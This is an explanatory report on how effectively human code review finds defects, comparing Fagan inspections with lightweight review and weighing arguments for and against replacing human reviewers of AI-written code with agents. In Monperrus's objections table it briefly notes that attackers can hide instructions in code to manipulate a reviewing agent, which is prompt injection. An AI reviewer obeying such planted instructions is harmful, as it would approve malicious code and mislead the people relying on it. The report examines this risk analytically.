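# How well human code review catches defects in AI-written code, especially in safety-critical software

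## What code review is and how its effectiveness is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before the project accepts it. Developers use it alongside testing, in which they run the program and watch for failures. Because reviewers read the code itself, they can notice a mistake that no test triggers, or object to code that runs correctly but will be hard for the next developer to change.

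Language models, the systems behind tools such as Claude and ChatGPT, now write a large part of the new code at some companies, and developers commonly cite human review as the safeguard. The importance of that review depends on what the software does. Software is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage, as with the code in a brake controller or an infusion pump. The standards that govern such software grade it by the harm a failure could cause and set stricter checks for higher grades.

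### One change, from author to merge

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes step by step how code is reviewed for Google's Chrome browser, whose developers work in the open. Suppose a developer wants to fix the way the browser reads certain dates. She edits two files. The version-control system, which stores every accepted version of the code, compares her files with the current ones and produces a diff, which shows the lines she removed and added, with a little unchanged code around them. She uploads the diff to a review tool and invites one or more colleagues to look at it.

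A reviewer reads the diff and either approves it with the keyword "lgtm" ("looks good to me") or proposes improvements. The author answers each comment with a fix or a reply. Each revised version appears in the same review and starts another round, until the reviewers are satisfied. The author can then merge the change into the shared main copy of the code. On GitHub and similar sites, developers call the submitted change a pull request.

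Chrome requires a review of every change, but an approval ("lgtm") doesn't show whether the reviewer skimmed the diff or traced its logic line by line. Krutauz and colleagues therefore had to infer the depth of review by counting changes that went in without any discussion, changes that only their own author had approved, and "rushed" reviews, which went faster than 200 lines of code an hour.

### The older form: inspection

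*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a much stricter procedure that Michael Fagan had developed at IBM. The inspection team has about four people: a trained moderator who leads it, the program's designer, the coder and a tester. If one person has filled several of those roles, programmers from related projects take the vacant places. The team inspects the code after it first compiles without errors.

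Textbooks usually divide the process into six steps. Fagan's article lists five, leaving out planning, which NASA treats as a separate phase in its inspection guidance. The table shows the six steps beside their nearest counterparts in a review like Chrome's.

| Step | Fagan's inspection | Lightweight review |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The moderator picks the team and schedules the sessions | The author invites reviewers |
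| Overview | The designer explains the design to the team (Fagan thought this unnecessary for code) | The author writes a short description |
| Preparation | Each member studies the material alone, at about 125 lines of code an hour | The reviewer reads the diff at any pace |
| Inspection | The team meets; a reader paraphrases the material, taking every branch at least once, at about 150 lines an hour | Reviewers write comments in the tool, usually without a meeting |
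| Rework | The author resolves every recorded error | The author fixes the code or replies |
| Follow-up | The moderator checks every fix; if rework touched more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again | The reviewer looks at the new version |

The rates in the table are for systems programming, such as operating system code. Fagan also advised against sessions longer than two hours because teams found fewer errors after that, so one session covers about 300 lines. He put the whole process at 90 to 100 person-hours for a team of four, which fits his hourly rates if the figure is for roughly a thousand lines. Few projects would spend that much time on every routine change.

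The two forms differ in purpose as well as cost. In an inspection meeting, the team only looks for errors. The moderator records each one, classifies it by type and severity, and stops any discussion of solutions. Fagan (2002) justified this restriction in *A History of Software Inspections* by reporting that teams found markedly fewer defects when he let them pursue even one other objective, such as comparing designs. He was describing his own experiments and gave no data, and by then he ran a company that taught the method, so the claim needs some caution. Lightweight review developed in open-source projects, whose members were too scattered to meet, and commercial firms later adopted it. Krutauz and colleagues cite a series of studies in which its focus has moved from finding defects early towards discussing problems and sharing knowledge. If Fagan was right, this shift could mean that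 reviewers find fewer defects.

It is less clear whether reviewers lost much by giving up the meeting. Fagan wrote in 1976 that participants found some flagrant errors while preparing, but nowhere near as many as in the meeting. By contrast, Tian (2007), summarising later findings in *Software Quality Engineering*, wrote that inspectors detect most defects during preparation and use the meeting to consolidate their lists. If Tian is right, a lone reviewer who reads a diff as carefully as a Fagan inspector would is still doing the part of an inspection that finds most defects.

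### What counts as a defect, and how to score a review

A defect here means a mistake in code that can make the software behave wrongly, be insecure or be hard to change. Functional defects affect behaviour, while maintainability defects affect later changes. In 1976, Fagan defined an error as a condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the expected or specified result, but his reporting form also had lines for maintainability and code comments. If a study counts misleading variable names as defects, it will report that reviewers found more defects than if it counts only wrong behaviour.

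Detection effectiveness is the share of the defects present that the review finds:

effectiveness = defects found / (defects found + defects escaped)

An escaped defect is one that was present during the review but that nobody found. Sources use different names for the share of defects that a review finds. Fagan called it "error detection efficiency", and *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) uses "defect removal efficiency" and "inspection yield". *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) calls it "effectiveness" and uses "efficiency" for the number of defects found per hour of staff time.

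A more effective review can be less efficient. If a change has ten defects, a reviewer who finds four in half an hour has an effectiveness of 40% and an efficiency of eight defects an hour. A reviewer who finds eight in four hours has an effectiveness of 80% and an efficiency of two defects an hour. A manager with a backlog may prefer the faster review, but for a brake controller, the six defects it missed matter more than its efficiency.

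Reviewers also flag code that is correct. These false positives take up the author's time and, if they aren't removed from a study's data, inflate the count of defects found. Wagner discusses false positives from static analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. He and his co-workers had earlier studied three such tools for Java and found that on average 66% of the warnings were false, with a range from 31% to 96%. He notes that sorting the true warnings from the false essentially amounts to reviewing the code.

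### The unknown denominator

The defects a review finds are easy to count, but the ones it misses are not, because nobody has identified them yet. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) even calls it impossible to count the defects in a system before it has been in operation for a while. Researchers work around this problem in three ways, each of which distorts the result differently.

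In a **seeded-defect** experiment, the experimenter plants known defects in the code and counts how many the reviewers find, which gives the exact share of planted defects found. Mills proposed the idea in 1972 for testing, as a way to estimate the number of natural defects. If testers find eight of ten planted defects and 20 natural ones, they have presumably found 80% of the natural ones too, so there were 25 in total and five remain. This estimate works only if planted and natural defects are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues report the objection of Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find, in which case a seeded experiment overstates how well reviewers do. Experimenters can reduce the problem by planting mistakes that developers really made. In the NASA experiments that supplied Briand and colleagues with their data, the defects in two specifications for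 satellite ground software had been discovered in later phases of the original projects.

**Defects reported later.** A project can instead wait and add any defects found in testing and use to the denominator. Fagan's example is a business program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and the developers found eight more per thousand in unit testing and while preparing the acceptance test. The acceptance test and six months of use revealed no others. The ratio is 38 out of 46, or 82%. It can only fall with time, because any error found later would increase the denominator.

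How far it would fall depends on how often the remaining defects cause failures. Wagner cites work by Adams in which the failure probabilities of faults followed a geometric progression, so some faults cause failures far more often than others. A defect that needs a rare combination of inputs can sit in a program for years without being counted. Such a defect arguably hardly matters in ordinary software, but in safety-critical software the rare combination may occur during an emergency, when people depend on the code.

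Record-keeping also makes it harder to measure how well review works. To connect a later bug with an earlier review, Krutauz and colleagues had to trace the bug from the bug tracker to the commit (the recorded change) that fixed it, then to the files and their past reviews. They counted a bug against a release if somebody reported it before the next release. They were replicating a study by McIntosh and colleagues, which had to leave out Android and LibreOffice because too many reviews in those projects had no link to a bug report.

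Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of deer in a forest. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many of the next catch are marked. Researchers first applied the method to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). There it estimates the number of defects in the code. Each reviewer reads the code alone, which corresponds to one day's trapping, and a defect that two reviewers both report corresponds to a recaptured animal.

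Suppose that Ann finds 12 defects in a change, Ben finds 10, and six appear on both lists. Of Ben's ten, Ann had caught six, or 60%. If Ben's ten are a fair sample of all the defects, then Ann caught about 60% of all of them, and her 12 must be 60% of 20. In general, with n₁ and n₂ for the two counts and m for the overlap:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects. Their joint effectiveness is 16 / 20, or 80%, which leaves an estimated four defects in the code.

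The method's weak point is its assumption of a fair sample, which requires every defect to be equally easy to find. In practice, some defects are harder to find than others. If the change also held ten defects that neither Ann nor Ben could have seen, say because both misunderstand how a sensor reports its units, their lists would be the same. The estimate would therefore still be 20, but the true total would be 30 and the true effectiveness 53%. The estimate would also be 20 if there were 100 such defects.

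Nor does the error need complete blindness. Take ten easy defects, each of which Ann and Ben each have a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. On average each reports 11 defects, with 8.3 in common. The formula gives a total of about 14.6 and an effectiveness of 94%. They have really found 13.7 of 30, or 46%. Write a and b for the average chance that Ann and Ben respectively find a defect, and c for the covariance of those chances across the defects, which is positive when what is hard for one is hard for the other. The expected overlap is then N(ab + c), where N is the true total, and the estimate comes out near

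N × ab / (ab + c)

which is too low whenever c is above zero. These are correlated misses: two checks that tend to overlook the same defects catch less together than independent checks would, and on paper they look better than they are.

Real inspection data show the same bias. Briand and colleagues took eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, each of which six to eight NASA professionals had read separately, and applied six estimators to every possible team of two to six readers. The estimates generally ran low. With fewer than four readers, no estimator met their standard of a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers. With three readers, one of the better estimators, designed to allow for easy and hard defects, had a median error of −27%. If the 80% in the worked example rested on a total that was 27% too low, the true figure would be about 58%. Requirements documents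 are prose, so the size of the error could differ for code. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates, attributes them to the unmet assumptions, and proposes a correction based on experience.

The method is even harder to apply to lightweight review. A pull request often has only one or two reviewers, and they can see each other's comments. If the first reviewer has already reported a defect, the second has little reason to report it again, so the overlap that the calculation depends on goes unrecorded.

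### The range of AI-written code

In this report, AI-written code means code that a language model mainly produced, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. With autocomplete, the model proposes the next line or block while a developer types, and the developer accepts it with a keystroke. A developer can also describe a function in a chat window, read the answer and paste it in. Coding agents work the most independently. They are language models that use tools to read, write, run and test code over many steps, and they may open pull requests by themselves.

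The number of people who read AI-written code before it merges depends on how the AI is used. A developer who accepts an autocompleted line has at least had it on the screen, so the reviewer is a second reader. When an agent submits a whole pull request, the reviewer may be the first person to read any of it.

Most figures for the share of code that AI writes are self-reported by the companies that build the models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google reported 75% for its own new code in April 2026. The two companies may not count in the same way, since a line that a model drafted and a person then rewrote could be counted as either AI-written or human-written. The percentages also don't measure how closely anyone read the code before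 it was merged.

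## Three views on human review of AI-written code

People who write about code review disagree on whether a person still needs to read code written by a coding agent. Many want a person to approve every change, because they argue that only people know what the code is for and can take responsibility for what it does. Others would let agents review all but the riskiest changes. A group at Carnegie Mellon University thinks that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on each team's skill and working practices.

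### The case for mandatory human review

In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani wants developers to show that a change works before anyone reviews it. His ideal pull request includes the change's purpose, proof that it works, its level of risk, a note of which parts AI wrote, and one or two places where the reviewer should look. AI tools can do a first review, but on a team, a person then considers the change's intent and risk before signing off.

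A reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether a change is the right one. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a hospital's list of drug orders, and the agent removes a sorting step that looks redundant. Every test passes. A colleague who knows that the pharmacy works through the list from the top, most urgent first, would object, but no file in the project records that habit. Osmani calls this kind of knowledge institutional context. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, from 2025, also leaves architecture trade-offs, mentoring and decisions about whether to build a feature to people. GitHub sells an AI reviewer, so it has no obvious reason to play down what such tools can do, although it may want to reassure customers who fear losing control.

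Osmani is strictest about security. If a change touches logins, payments, secret keys or untrusted input, he wants a security tool to scan it and a person to work out how an attacker could exploit it. He also values what reviewers learn, because an on-call engineer will struggle to repair code that nobody on the team can explain.

Another view concerns accountability, a named person's duty to answer for a change and its consequences. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, writes that a computer can never be accountable, so the person who submits a change must supply both the accountability and the evidence. The server maker Oxide bases its internal guidance on the same idea; Willison (2025) credits the document to Bryan Cantrill. Engineers at Oxide are responsible for any code they generate and must review it themselves before asking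 a colleague to. Oxide recommends language models as extra reviewers but, like the Rust Project, doesn't accept their reviews in place of a person's. It also tells engineers to mostly stop generating code once peer review has begun. If the author answers each comment by regenerating the whole change, the reviewer has to start again every time.

In *The Final Bottleneck*, Armin Ronacher (2026), a well-known open-source developer, argues that whoever answers for code also has to read it. Machines can't be accountable, so people have to be, and for that they must be able to understand what the machines produce. He accepts that review then limits how fast a project can move. One remedy he describes is to restrict what comes in, as the Pi project does by automatically closing pull requests from people it doesn't already trust.

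Being accountable for code may not require understanding it, since managers routinely answer for work they haven't inspected. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines the writings of four prominent practitioners, including Ronacher and Willison, and finds that all four leave ownership of the outcome with the human. One of them, Mitchell Hashimoto, pleads with developers never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review. But the study also quotes a developer who no longer reads much code. Ronacher recalls that when weaving moved into factories, individual weavers stopped being responsible for bad cloth and the factory simply replaced it. He admits that accountability for software might move upwards in the same way, though he doesn't see how. That arrangement works for goods a firm can replace, but it suits a brake controller badly because faulty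 code may hurt somebody before anyone replaces it.

Except for the one about security, these arguments hardly depend on how many defects a reviewer finds. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, agrees that developers shouldn't think of review as a way to catch bugs. He values it for steering the code base and helping people communicate. A company that shares his view has good reasons to keep human review, but it needs separate evidence to present that review as its protection against defects.

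Some defenders of human review have also begun to accept less of it. Five months after his first article, Osmani wrote in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that there was now too much code for a person to read every line. He recommends sampling and spot checks, with careful reading only where a failure would do serious harm. He still wants a person to be responsible for every merge, partly because AI models of the same family tend to share blind spots and may confidently approve the same mistake. Willison (2026) finds it disturbing that his careful way of working with agents has started to converge with "vibe coding", in which a developer accepts AI-written code without really reviewing it.

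If the person who merges a change hasn't read it, their approval mainly records whom to blame. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system with this problem. Agents do much of the reviewing, only people can merge, and a permanent log ties each decision to the person who made it. The paper acknowledges that an over-reliant developer might still approve a confident but misleading security report from an agent. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to raise a warning, without adequate checking.

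### The case for replacing human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that because of that difficulty, most changes should no longer require human approval. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, relies on existing studies and presents no new data.

Monperrus starts from four goals of code review that earlier research at Microsoft had identified: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He argues that agents can meet all four more cheaply and quickly than people can. A human reviewer mostly reads the diff, while an agent can also read the complete files, the tests, the change history and the documentation. It can write a fix, run the tests and finish the review without waiting for a colleague, and it doesn't tire. To pass on knowledge, it can write an explanation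 of every change when it is merged. Monperrus offers no separate argument for team awareness, and he concedes that teams would lose some of the informal conversation through which they share unwritten knowledge. He suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate.

Monperrus's main evidence that agents are capable enough is SWE-bench, which tests whether they can resolve real issues from open-source Python projects. Early systems resolved under 2% of them, and by late 2025 the best resolved more than 70%. But an agent passes when its patch satisfies the project's tests, and a reviewer is there largely to notice problems the tests don't cover. On reviewing itself, he relies mostly on studies from 2022 and 2023, which are too old to show how well current agents review code.

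Monperrus's doubts about human reviewers are better supported. Czerwonka and Greiler write in the abstract of *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper based on experience at Microsoft, that reviews "often do not find functionality issues that should block a code submission". But Monperrus adopts the stronger claim in the paper's title.

Monperrus next argues that having an agent write the code and a person review it, as most companies now do, provides only the appearance of assurance. A model can produce hundreds of lines of plausible, consistent code with a subtle error in it, and a person reading the diff will struggle to see it. In his account, the reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass and checking it closely would take too much effort. If true, this is the most damaging claim in the paper. But he again cites the 2015 Microsoft paper, which predates coding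 agents by years and so can't show how people review their code.

A person is arguably more independent of a language model than a second language model is, so part of this step in Monperrus's argument also works against him. He says that review used to depend on one human independently checking another, and that this assumption fails when an agent writes the code.

Monperrus estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. If agents quadrupled the amount of code and each change took as long to review as before, that would rise to 40–60%. Few teams would accept this, so either the review queue would grow or people would read less carefully. In *party of one for code review*, Kent Beck draws much the same conclusion from his own work with an AI assistant, writing that the economics of review were already strained and now no longer work.

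From these steps Monperrus concludes that mandatory human review costs more than it is worth for routine changes. His comparison can be put as a formula. A human review that follows an agent's review pays for itself if

n × p × L > C

where n is the average number of defects still in the change, p is the chance that the person finds any one of them, L is the loss avoided by catching it and C is the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose that one change in ten still contains a defect, that the reviewer finds 30% of such defects, and that a review costs $100. Each defect caught then costs about $3,300. That is too much for a misaligned button and very little for a fault in an infusion pump. Even if the reviewer found only 1% of the remaining defects, the price would be $100,000 each, which a manufacturer of medical devices might gladly pay. Monperrus gives no estimates of n or p, so his statement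 that the balance has already tipped is a judgement about quantities that he hasn't measured.

He does allow for a high L. He proposes that an independent agent review each change and approve most bug fixes, small features and updates. People step in when the agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a risk threshold. He reserves human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. In his conclusion, he adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This would cover the hospital's drug list, provided somebody realised the requirement existed.

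Monperrus answers five objections:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Agents can miss unfamiliar defects and approve the change without expressing any doubt | Require several independent agents to agree, and train them to report uncertainty |
| A model that writes insecure code may overlook the same weaknesses when it reviews | Use models that specialise in security |
| An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code (prompt injection) | Treat this as a major threat; no complete defence exists yet |
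| Only people can judge whether a change fits the system's architecture | Use design documents and separate architecture reviews, since reviewers of pull requests mostly comment on surface matters anyway |
| Ethics and legal responsibility require a human decision | Deal with ethics when setting requirements and monitoring the product; send uncertain or high-risk changes to a person |

Using several agents would be a weaker remedy if they tended to miss the same defects. If each of three agents misses 30% of the defects, and their misses are independent, 2.7% of the defects get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all miss the same ones, 30% do. Prompt injection is a worse problem for his proposal, because he admits that it has no full solution and that human reviewers aren't exposed to it.

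Monperrus's exception for high-risk code is hard to reconcile with his claim about false assurance. If reviewers approve an agent's code because it looks right, they could do the same with brake controller code. He could reply that reviewers with far fewer changes to read would have time to read them properly. This is plausible, but it makes the effectiveness of human review depend on workload and organisation, which brings him close to the Carnegie Mellon group's view.

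### The case that the team decides

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tried to explain why people report such different experiences. They had first measured how developers on GitHub review agents' pull requests, but some of their results reversed when they counted in a different but equally defensible way. They decided they needed a theory of causes before more measurements would help, and they built one from what software developers had published about code review.

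The group collected 38,709 documents (31,079 Reddit threads and 7,630 web articles). To avoid favouring one side, they used paired queries to find articles, such as one about how AI is changing review and one about why review hasn't fundamentally changed. They filtered the documents by keyword, then used a language model to classify which were about code review. They kept the roughly 9,100 from 2025 and 2026 and drew a random sample of 3,100, stratified by source.

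Three copies of a language model then labelled each passage with short descriptions of its content, known as codes. One had neutral instructions, one looked for ways AI might harm review, and one looked for ways it might help. Each code had to come with a verbatim quotation that a person could check. The researchers had a model extract causal claims from the resulting 4,838 codes, but this produced about 15,000 shallow and overlapping statements. They therefore worked out the theory by hand and used the model to search for supporting and opposing quotations.

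The finished theory has 26 constructs, which are factors such as review load or code quality, and 67 relationships between them. In 64 of these, an increase in one factor either raises or lowers another. The other three are contested, meaning the direction depends on circumstances. For example, a policy on human review can shorten delays if it covers only risky changes and lengthen them if it covers every change.

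In this theory, most of the ways AI-written code affects review involve either review depth, which is how much attention a reviewer gives a change, or reviewer skill. Agents write more code, so each reviewer has more to read and reads less closely. Reviewers also relax when code has surface plausibility, meaning that it looks clean and idiomatic whether or not it is correct. As a result, they find fewer defects. Some of the damage happens even at full depth, because if no human author had a reason for writing the code a certain way, the reviewer has no intent to check it against.

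Shallow review also makes later reviews worse. People learn to review and come to understand the code base by reading closely, so a team that skims will become less able to spot defects. The researchers describe this as a feedback loop, and it can also work in reverse, as sceptical reviewers read more closely and get better at reviewing.

This is what Agarwal and colleagues mean when they say that AI doesn't determine whether its effect is positive or negative. Two teams might adopt the same agent. One keeps its old process, and its reviewers skim more and more changes. The other sends routine changes through automated checks, makes a named person responsible for each risky change and gives that person time to read it. According to the theory, review should get worse in the first team and may get better in the second.

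The theory is untested. The researchers present it as a proposal and say another group could have chosen different constructs and relationships. Their sources overrepresent vocal early adopters, include vendors' advertising and may include AI-written text. A claim repeated in hundreds of blog posts can still be false. The theory does offer claims precise enough to test and some useful distinctions. For example, the researchers split review rigour, a single factor in an early draft, into depth, skill, efficiency and effectiveness. A study that measures only how long reviewers spend on a change can't distinguish these factors.

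Some evidence also suggests that outcomes depend less on the team than this theory implies. Osmani cites Faros AI data covering 22,000 developers, in which teams with mature engineering practices suffered as much from heavy AI use as other teams. Faros sells products in this market, as Osmani points out, and practices that were mature before agents arrived may not be the ones that help now. Still, if the finding holds up, good process protects a team less than the theory implies. Even under the theory, outcomes also depend on how capable automated reviewers are, and a team can choose among those reviewers but can't improve them at will.

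### Where the three views agree

Hardly anyone on any side still expects people to read every line that agents write. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, the weakness that both Monperrus and the Carnegie Mellon group emphasise.

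All three views also lead to sorting changes by risk. Half of the developers in the survey already required extra human review for high-risk changes. Aviator's *GitHub's David Poll on the Future of Code Review* (2026), an interview with the head of GitHub's code review organisation, likewise argues that what matters is where reviewers direct their attention. In practice, Osmani's later position is close to Monperrus's, since both would have AI review everything and people read the dangerous parts. They differ over routine changes, where Osmani wants a person to be responsible for the merge and Monperrus would let an agent approve it.

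It is less clear what developers now do when they say they review agents' code. In 2025 GitHub reported, based on interviews, that reviewers were as hard on AI-written changes as on their colleagues'. In the later survey, only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code roughly as they reviewed others, and 57% said they checked them more closely for needless size or complexity. Only 21% relied on another developer to check an agent's code. For many of the rest, the only human reviewer may be the person who ran the agent. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many defects developers catch.

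### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to eight questions:

1. **How many of the defects in a change do human reviewers find?** Monperrus thinks they are unreliable at finding deep errors in logic, while many defenders of human review value it mainly for other reasons.
2. **Does clean, readable code help reviewers to find defects, or does it hide them?** Developers have long treated readability as an aid to review, but the Carnegie Mellon theory predicts that polish makes reviewers less attentive.
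3. **Do people notice when AI-written code is wrong?** Monperrus expects them to approve it because it looks right. The Carnegie Mellon group expects sceptical reviewers to do better.
4. **Does review become shallower when AI multiplies the volume of code?** Monperrus considers this unavoidable as long as people must approve everything, whereas the Carnegie Mellon group thinks that a team can prevent it.
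5. **What does a reviewer lose when the author is an AI system, and does a named person's accountability make up for it?** Ronacher and Oxide put responsibility first, but a person can accept responsibility for code without reading it.
6. **Can AI reviewers replace human ones, or only support them?** Much depends on whether they overlook the same defects as the models that wrote the code.
7. **What do safety standards require of code review?** Monperrus exempts regulated code from his proposal, so it matters what the rules demand and whether an agent's approval could satisfy them.
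8. **How far can anyone rely on human review when a software failure can injure or kill?** Monperrus and Osmani would both keep people involved in such cases, but neither estimates how many dangerous defects those people would miss.

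## How many defects human reviewers find

Since the 1970s, researchers have measured what share of defects human reviewers find, almost always in code that people wrote. The results range from under 10% to over 90%. There is plenty of data on what reviewers comment on in everyday pull requests, but very little on the share of defects they find.

### Formal inspections

The best-known figure, Fagan's 82% from 1976, combines inspections of a program's design with inspections of its code. The team therefore had two chances to catch a design error but only one to catch a coding error. If the inspections were equally effective, each found between 58% and 82% of the errors present. The lower figure applies if every error was already in the design, because the first inspection would then find 58% of the errors and the second would find 58% of the remaining 42%, for a total of 82%. Later writers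 cite Briand as reporting that inspections find 57% of defects on average, which is close to the lower figure.

Wagner's 2006 survey of 68 papers on defect detection reports lower typical values. The inspections it covers found a mean of 34% of defects and a median of 30%, with a range from 8.5% to 92.7%. Testing found more, with a mean of 50% and a median of 47%, though its range was almost as wide.

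These averages are rough. Wagner often didn't know a study's size, so he gave a single experiment the same weight as an average over many projects. He also counted any reading of a document to find defects as inspection, including requirements and designs. His 30% is a reasonable first guess for one careful reading, but it doesn't measure code review as developers practise it now.

Inspections can still be worthwhile despite their lower effectiveness, because the defects they find take less time to remove. A reviewer who finds a defect already knows where it is, while a tester who sees the program fail must still search for the cause. In Wagner's data, removing a defect took an average of 2.7 staff-hours after a code review and 8.4 after a system test. Once the software was in use, it took about 27, even after he excluded two extreme cases.

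### Why the results vary so much

Some of the variation comes from the review process. Fagan's inspectors followed strict rules, while Wagner's survey also covers looser forms such as walkthroughs, which require no preparation. The measured rate also depends on how many of the program's defects are known. Suppose the program in Fagan's example contained another 20 errors per thousand statements that nobody encountered in its first six months of use. The inspections would then have found 38 of 66, or 58%.

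Reviewers also find some types of defect far more easily than others. Wagner's figures for each type come from a 1987 experiment by Basili and Selby that compared reading code with testing it. The table converts his figures from the share of defects missed to the share found.

| Type of defect | Found by reading | Found by functional testing |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (a wrong formula) | 71% | 64% |
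| Initialisation (a wrong or missing starting value) | 65% | 75% |
| Interface (parts that don't fit together) | 47% | 31% |
| Control (a wrong branch or loop) | 43% | 67% |
| Data (wrong use of a data structure) | 21% | 28% |
| Cosmetic (such as a misspelt message) | 17% | 8% |

At these rates, the same reviewers could find very different shares of the defects on different projects, depending on the types of defect. They would find 61% if 80% of the defects were computation errors and 20% were data errors, but only 31% if the proportions were reversed. In the table, readers did better on interface errors and testers did better on control errors, which may be why projects use both methods, though Wagner warns against generalising from one study.

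Finally, reviewers differ in how well they know the code. Czerwonka and Greiler reported in 2015 that when Microsoft developers reviewed a part of the code base for the first time, the people who had written the changes considered only 33% of the reviewers' comments useful. By the third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%. A useful comment needn't concern a defect, so this evidence is indirect, but the doubling suggests that familiarity makes a large difference.

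### What reviewers find in lightweight review

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. They watched 17 developers and testers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by content. Finding defects was the main motivation for review, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and those mostly addressed minor, low-level logic errors.

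The sampling method may have made defects look rarer than they were. The sample consisted of 200 discussion threads with at least two comments each. If a reviewer pointed out a bug and the programmer fixed it without replying, the thread had only one comment and couldn't be included.

Two years later, Czerwonka and Greiler reported the same pattern at Microsoft, where about 15% of comments indicated a possible defect and at least 50% concerned maintainability. Their paper is a two-page summary of a talk and doesn't explain how they classified the comments. *DevReplay* (2020), which presents a tool for repairing code automatically, cites earlier studies for the claim that 75% of discussions about revising a change concern maintenance and 15% concern functional issues.

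None of these figures is a detection rate, meaning the share of existing defects that reviewers find, although people often quote the 15% as one. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly makes this objection to the Microsoft paper. Suppose a reviewer writes 20 comments on a change and three of them identify real defects. Then 15% of her comments are about defects, whether the change contained three defects and she found them all or it contained 30 and she found 10%. A team could also raise its percentage without finding any more defects by forbidding comments about variable names.

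In the Microsoft data, most review comments are about something other than defects, and the defects that reviewers do mention are often minor. This supports a narrower claim than the title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. Monperrus may still be right that human reviewers are unreliable at finding deep errors in logic, but evidence for that has to come from studies that also count the defects reviewers missed.

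### Review and defects after release

Other studies have tested whether well-reviewed code causes fewer problems after release. McIntosh and colleagues did this in the mid-2010s for several open-source projects, including Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Krutauz and colleagues repeated the Qt analysis in 2020 and extended it to Chrome.

Both groups built statistical models to predict the number of post-release defects in each directory of the code. Some of the predictors were traditional, such as the amount of code, the number of people who had changed it and the number of earlier defects. Others were measures of the reviews, such as the length of the discussion and the number of rushed approvals. If thorough review prevents defects, the review measures should improve the predictions.

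Adding review measures barely improved the models' ability to explain defects. For Qt 5.0, the full model explained 62% of the variation in defects, compared with 61% without the review measures. For Qt 5.1, the figures were 66% and 64%. The effects of individual measures also varied between datasets. Rushed reviews were among the strongest predictors for Qt 5.1 but dropped out of McIntosh's model for 5.0, and in Chrome most review measures had no significant effect. When Krutauz and colleagues discussed these results with McIntosh, he said he didn't believe that review measures could outweigh the traditional ones.

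This is weak evidence against review itself. Chrome requires a review of every change, so the data include no comparable unreviewed code. If reviewers caught 30% of the defects in every directory, they would prevent many failures, but the statistical models would still show no effect because review would be equally good everywhere. Developers may also review dangerous files more carefully, which would hide some of the benefit. The results do undermine the idea that a project can judge the quality of its reviews by counting comments and measuring how fast people approve changes.

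### An experiment with two planted vulnerabilities

A seeded-defect experiment avoids these problems. For *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues planted two vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit) in a 160-line Java change that let people register for a web service. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The researchers first tried the task on two security engineers, who each found both vulnerabilities.

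Of the 522 people who opened the online experiment, 165 finished it, and the researchers excluded 15. Of the remaining 150, 71% had at least three years of professional experience and 65% reviewed code daily. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first was asked for an ordinary review, and the other three were told that the researchers were interested in security problems. Two of those three groups also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to the change, and the other had seven, all relevant.

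| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Altogether, 92 people found at least one vulnerability. The counts imply that 43 found both and 58 found neither.

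Each reviewer in the study by Braz and colleagues had two vulnerabilities to find. The 33 reviewers in the ordinary group found 8 of a possible 66, or 12%, while those with a security instruction found 127 of 234, or 54%. Detection was therefore about four and a half times as likely with the instruction. Braz and colleagues write that it was eight times more likely, but they are comparing odds, the number of detections divided by the number of misses. The odds were 127 to 107 with the instruction and 8 to 58 without it, a ratio of 8.6.

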